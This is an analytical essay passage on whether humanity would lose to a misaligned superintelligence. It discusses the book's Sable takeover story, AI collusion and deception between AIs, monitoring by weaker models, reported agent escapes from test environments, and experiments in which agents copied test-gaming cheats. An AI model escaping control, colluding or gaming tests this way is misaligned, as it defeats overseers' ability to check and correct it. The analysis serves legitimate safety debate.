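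In *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five AI researchers interviewed by Forethought imagined replacing each employee of an AI company with 30 digital copies that think 30 times faster, which would multiply the company's mental labor by 900. They expected computing power for experiments to limit progress, but thought the AIs could learn much more from each experiment. AI experiments run on computers, so laboratory work with living cells would probably be harder to speed up.

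Hardly anyone has worked out how long a particular technology would take. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Ho (2026) point out that people have thought hard about how capable AIs might become but very little about how difficult nanotechnology would be for them. They could name only one public study of the kind they want. In it, Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labor and found that it could double in size within weeks. Until someone does similar work for biology, "under a week" remains a wild guess, as the authors themselves call it.

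### "Grown, not crafted"

Lee thinks no amount of thought would be enough, and he finds support in the book. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the way engineers grow AIs to evolution, which would produce something other than the peacock's tail if it ran again, and they write that "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are". Lee agrees, but he says living things are grown too, so a superintelligence couldn't predict what the organisms it invented would do. It would have to try them out, slowly and with many mistakes. He thinks the same is true of wars, elections and cultural change.

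Lee's objection is a good one against an AI that designs life as easily as a child stacks bricks. It is weaker against an AI that works by trial and error, as AI companies do. Those companies can't predict what training will produce, yet they reliably get more capable systems by making many attempts and keeping what works. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this method fails to produce the right goals, but that problem doesn't apply to a microscopic factory, which has no goals. An engineer can also choose simpler systems that are easier to predict. Both approaches still require experiments, which take time, so Lee's objection casts more doubt on the one-week timeline than on whether the AI would eventually succeed.

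### Intelligence and authority

Lee uses the example of scientists in the Second World War to argue that even a brilliant inventor may end up without power, and Kraus also says that intelligence is not the same as power. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, develops the idea in *The mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026). If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, he writes, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, the most intelligent people don't run the world. Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and that Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate.

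The book's definition of superintelligence partly avoids this dilemma, since "almost every mental task" presumably includes persuasion and political judgment as well as physics. But Patel also observes that companies are making AIs smarter by training them on tasks such as coding, which has little to do with gaining power. And some authority comes from holding an office rather than from skill, so a machine better than every politician at politics would still not be president, though it might work through someone who was.

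It is uncertain how far persuasion could take a superintelligence. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* (2025) collects human feats that sound impossible, such as the drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán running his cartel from prison, and an FBI negotiator persuading two armed bank robbers to surrender over the phone. Readers replied that Guzmán had suitcases of cash and a brother on the outside, and that surrender is often the sensible choice for robbers surrounded by police. One gave a better example, the Russian revolutionary Sergey Nechayev, who won over his prison guards with propaganda and got them to connect him with a terrorist group outside.

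Patel expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, rather than one AI to outwit the world. That may not be reassuring, because people could lose their influence without a conflict if they handed over more and more decisions to machines that made better ones.

### The obstacles in Sable's way

In the book's story, Sable overcomes many obstacles, and Kraus sees each as a place where people could stop a real AI. Developers could treat it as a warning when a model begins to think in a language they can't read. AI companies could more carefully guard the files that contain their models, and biological laboratories could improve their security. Cheap, fast language models could read everything a more powerful AI writes and look for signs of malice. In the story, though, Sable's makers do no real safety testing, and intelligence agencies that detect its attacks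 blame human hackers.

Even with a 90 percent chance of getting past each obstacle, an AI that faced ten of them would get past them all only about 35 percent of the time. That calculation assumes that the chances are independent and that one failure ends the attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject both assumptions, since they present Sable's route as one of many, and an AI that finds one route blocked can look for another. They also write that a smart AI "escapes before you know there's an issue", in which case people would get no chance to respond to a failure. Kraus's proposals are most useful against an AI that isn't yet that capable and has to avoid being caught because its developers could retrain it or shut it down.

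Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. These cases make it harder to assume that the first few obstacles would hold. But people found out about them, and Kraus's argument depends on that kind of detection.

### RAND's study of extinction

Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization that works on national security, examined the last stage of this process in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They hypothesized that in no scenario would AI conclusively cause human extinction, then tested this by asking whether nuclear war, disease or changes to the climate could kill everyone, given how numerous, widespread and adaptable people are. They thought nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but they couldn't rule out extinction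 in the other two cases, so they couldn't uphold their hypothesis.

Vermeer described the study for general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his colleagues concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to aim for it, control the physical systems involved, hide what it was doing and get people to help, and survive without people to maintain it. They considered this very difficult but not impossible.

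Two of the four requirements, physical control and human help, are part of premise 3. The first of the four conflicts with the book's account, in which people die as a side effect of the AI's other projects. A further objection, from Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, is that an AI that had already taken control would have as long as it liked and would no longer have to hide. RAND's findings are therefore more relevant to whether everyone would die than to whether humanity would lose.

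The requirement that the AI survive without human maintenance is relevant to the conflict itself. If the AI needed people for electricity and repairs, they would have some leverage over it, as long as they knew there was a conflict.

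## Would humans have comparable AIs on their side?

A person who is losing to a chess engine can run another copy of the engine and play the moves it recommends. Timothy B. Lee, in his review for Understanding AI, says this would give the person about an even chance of winning, and he thinks people could use AI against a rogue AI in the same way. In his view, the outcome depends on whether the best AI would be dramatically smarter than "humans advised by the second-best AI". He doubts it would be, because he expects rival laboratories to catch up within a few months.

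The second-best AI would have to be nearly as good as the best. By the Elo formula, someone copying the moves of a chess engine rated 100 points below the opponent could expect to score about 36 out of 100 over 100 games, but only about 9 if the rating difference were 400. The person would also have to follow the engine's advice. A reader commenting on *Contra Collier on IABIED* notes that teams of a human and a chess engine now make more mistakes than engines playing alone. If the same were true of defending a country, people might have to leave most decisions to their AI and would then depend on its loyalty.

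In chess, Stockfish tries to win for whichever side it is playing, so loyalty isn't a problem. But a copy of a misaligned AI would have the same goals as the original, so it might give people bad advice on purpose. Lee answers that developers can already change how a model behaves by giving it different instructions or training it further. He expects this to remain possible, so people could make copies of a rogue AI that were willing to help fight it.

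### Whether other AIs would help

Kraus makes a similar argument without relying on copying the enemy. He thinks there could easily be billions of highly competent AI agents by the time a superintelligence emerges, and it might struggle to defeat both them and eight billion people. The blog Planned Obsolescence compares using AI to defend against AI to the police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. Attackers can use AI to find security flaws in software, so developers already need AI to find and fix them quickly enough.

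In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a thousand AIs would be no help if each had its own strange goals. They concede that if people could make one AI in ten good, the good ones might strike a deal that saved a tenth of the universe for humanity. But they think people are nowhere near able to make even that many good.

*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* imagines a city of sociopaths governed by a few children. The children benefit while the sociopaths fight one another, and the children can reward anyone who reports a plot. But this works only until the sociopaths are strong enough to seize the treasure chest that holds the rewards. An AI that monitored other AIs would likewise have to be clever enough to see through their tricks, but not so clever that it might betray people itself.

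*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* describes how AIs with different goals might trust each other. They could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to check, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. People couldn't take part in such deals because they couldn't tell an honest design from a fraudulent one. The AIs might also respect each other's property while taking everything people owned, just as nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from his hens.

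These are good reasons to think that AIs could combine against people, but weaker reasons to think that they would. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that they would, but also gives the opposing view that the AIs would have no loyalty to each other either and that people would choose the conditions in which the AIs met. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) points out that an AI could deceive others about the code it was running. The post considers such close cooperation unlikely among AIs of roughly human ability, because evolution selected humans for understanding each other and developers would probably give that skill less weight when building AIs. This last reason is weaker now that companies build teams of AI agents to work together.

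Kraus thinks alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. Suppose a plot needed 100 AIs, and each had a 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one would report it would be over 99 percent if they decided independently, but might be little more than 5 percent if they were all copies of one model and reasoned alike. Having many AIs is therefore much less reassuring if they come from the same few models, or if similar training has given them similar faults. People would also have to believe the report and know what to do about it.

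The reply that the other AIs would be disloyal relies more on the book's earlier chapters than the rest of "We'd Lose" does. The chapter assumes one misaligned AI, but this reply requires nearly all capable AIs to be misaligned badly enough that they would not defend people. If so, Lee's second-best AI would be useless as an adviser. But the chapter would need another argument that humanity would lose if even a substantial minority of AIs were trustworthy.

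### Cheating that spreads between agents

Recent experiments show that AI agents can pick up bad behavior from each other without anyone intending it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Agents could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade.

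In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could see what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer checked the code, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats still went on to cheat.

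Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbors. One agent in each network always cheated, and 64 always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others. On the next problem, no agents cheated.

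The results undermine the assumption that each agent would decide independently whether to behave well. A defense made up of many AIs could fail all at once if one AI's misconduct made the others more likely to misbehave. The agents that copied the cheat were not conspiring, however. They had no common plan, made no secret agreements and were not trying to gain power. Many seem to have taken the word "accepted" as permission, and they also learned from the cheat how to pass a test that honest code couldn't.

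The experiments also give some support to Kraus's hope. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A mixture of models might therefore be safer than many copies of one, though Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting. In another team's study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a model from OpenAI.

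### Enhancing people instead

If people couldn't trust AIs, they might try to become more intelligent themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares support research on this, but in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* they say human enhancement could not keep up with unrestrained AI progress. They compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year the Ford Model T car went on sale. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, but nobody could have built one before the racing car, even with a 20-year head start.

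They think connecting brains to computers wouldn't change this much. Screens already deliver words about as fast as the brain can absorb them. To load a skill directly, a device would have to fit it into a person's existing thoughts and beliefs, and scientists don't yet know how the brain stores those. Even if they found out, an AI could do whatever the enhanced person did, thousands of times faster and on far more computers.

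The comparison is persuasive because brains are much harder to redesign than software. An AI company can test a change on many copies of a model and keep the best version, while an experiment on a person is slow and may do permanent harm. Yudkowsky and Soares do think smarter people might help humanity find a way out of the danger, but that would take time, which is one reason they want to stop AI development.

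### Does the argument need a fast takeoff?

Lee's second-best AI is useful only if the best isn't far ahead of it. Clara Collier thinks the book relies on a fast takeoff, in which AI rises rapidly from below human ability to far above it. She complains that the idea gets only two sentences in the introduction. Without some radical discontinuity, she finds it very hard to believe that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her essay that he doesn't believe his arguments depend on a fast takeoff.

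*Contra Collier on IABIED* takes his side. In the story, Sable can't improve itself much until well after humanity has lost power, and Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way to show that their case doesn't need an intelligence explosion. They say in the book that they could have told a story about "thousands of superhuman machine intelligences around the world", waiting for the right day to strike. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on their website, describes their version as especially slow.

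Collier replied that she had put her point too strongly, but that the story still needs a big jump. Sable's makers set it to think overnight, and by morning it has a workable escape plan that no earlier model could have carried out. She also asked why all the copies of Sable would stay loyal to each other throughout the takeover. Defenders of the book answered that earlier models in the story had similar thoughts, and that Sable was the first able to succeed.

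The faster AI improves, the more a given lead matters. Suppose one company is three months ahead of the next. If AI ability, on some measure, doubled every year, the company's best AI would be only about 19 percent ahead of its rival's. If ability doubled every week, the 13 doublings in those three months would put it about 8,000 times ahead. Nobody has such a measure of intelligence, but the example shows how a modest lead could become overwhelming.

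The chapter's argument is strong if one AI is that far ahead. The other AIs might be completely loyal to people and still be too weak to help, and people would have little time to notice the danger and respond. The argument would then require the leading AI to be misaligned, but it would not require every AI to be.

If several AIs stay close in ability as they improve over years, the leading AI might be able to beat any one of its rivals but not all of them together. Napoleon defeated most of the great powers of Europe separately before a coalition of them defeated him. Even misaligned AIs would have a reason to join a coalition against the leader, since a single winner could take everything.

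But a balance of power among AIs might not protect people. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals, yet between 1772 and 1795 they divided all of Poland among themselves. Sharing out a weaker country was one way to avoid fighting each other. If all the capable AIs were misaligned, they could do the same to humanity without any of them being far ahead of the others. So Yudkowsky is right that the argument doesn't strictly need a fast takeoff.

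Without one, however, the outcome depends on how many AIs would side with people and on what people did in the meantime. Collier credits Buck Shlegeris's review with the related point that the world will have changed a great deal by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, because weaker AIs will keep improving until then. People may or may not use those years to learn which AIs to trust. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that tests on weaker AIs would reveal how a much more powerful one would behave, but Kraus thinks they never make clear why the two would differ so sharply. Even a defender of the book conceded to Collier that nobody can easily predict how good alignment methods will be when the first superintelligence arrives. A contest among close rivals is therefore what the book would call a hard call.

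### The Riemann hypothesis

Kraus notes that Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis when its story begins. The hypothesis is a claim from 1859 about a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians verified the proof the next day with several checking programs.

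The proof came much sooner than many people expected. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that AI might help prove the hypothesis in 2050. Yudkowsky called it the mathematical result that people had named in advance as a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". His alarm is reasonable as far as mathematics goes, because this was the field's most famous unsolved problem and Claude helped solve it.

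But the proof isn't evidence that an AI could defeat humanity. Claude had expert help. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A computer can also check a proof, while a plan to deceive a government or build a weapon has to work on people and physical things. Williams suggests that an AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

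### How close the leading companies are

The proof did not put Anthropic far ahead of everyone else. According to Williams, OpenAI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September and released 706 significant results at once in October. Navier-Stokes is also one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In the book's story, no other AI is as smart as Sable, a choice that Yudkowsky and Soares defend on their website as partly a matter of realism. But in mathematics, at least, two companies solved Clay problems within three months of each other.

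That fits Lee's expectation of close rivals, and it makes it harder to assume that one company will build a superintelligence while everyone else has nothing comparable. It doesn't rule out a sudden breakthrough or a much better model that a company hasn't released, and it isn't evidence that the AIs would be loyal to humans. If the companies train their models in similar ways, the second-best AI may be nearly as capable as the best and have much the same faults.
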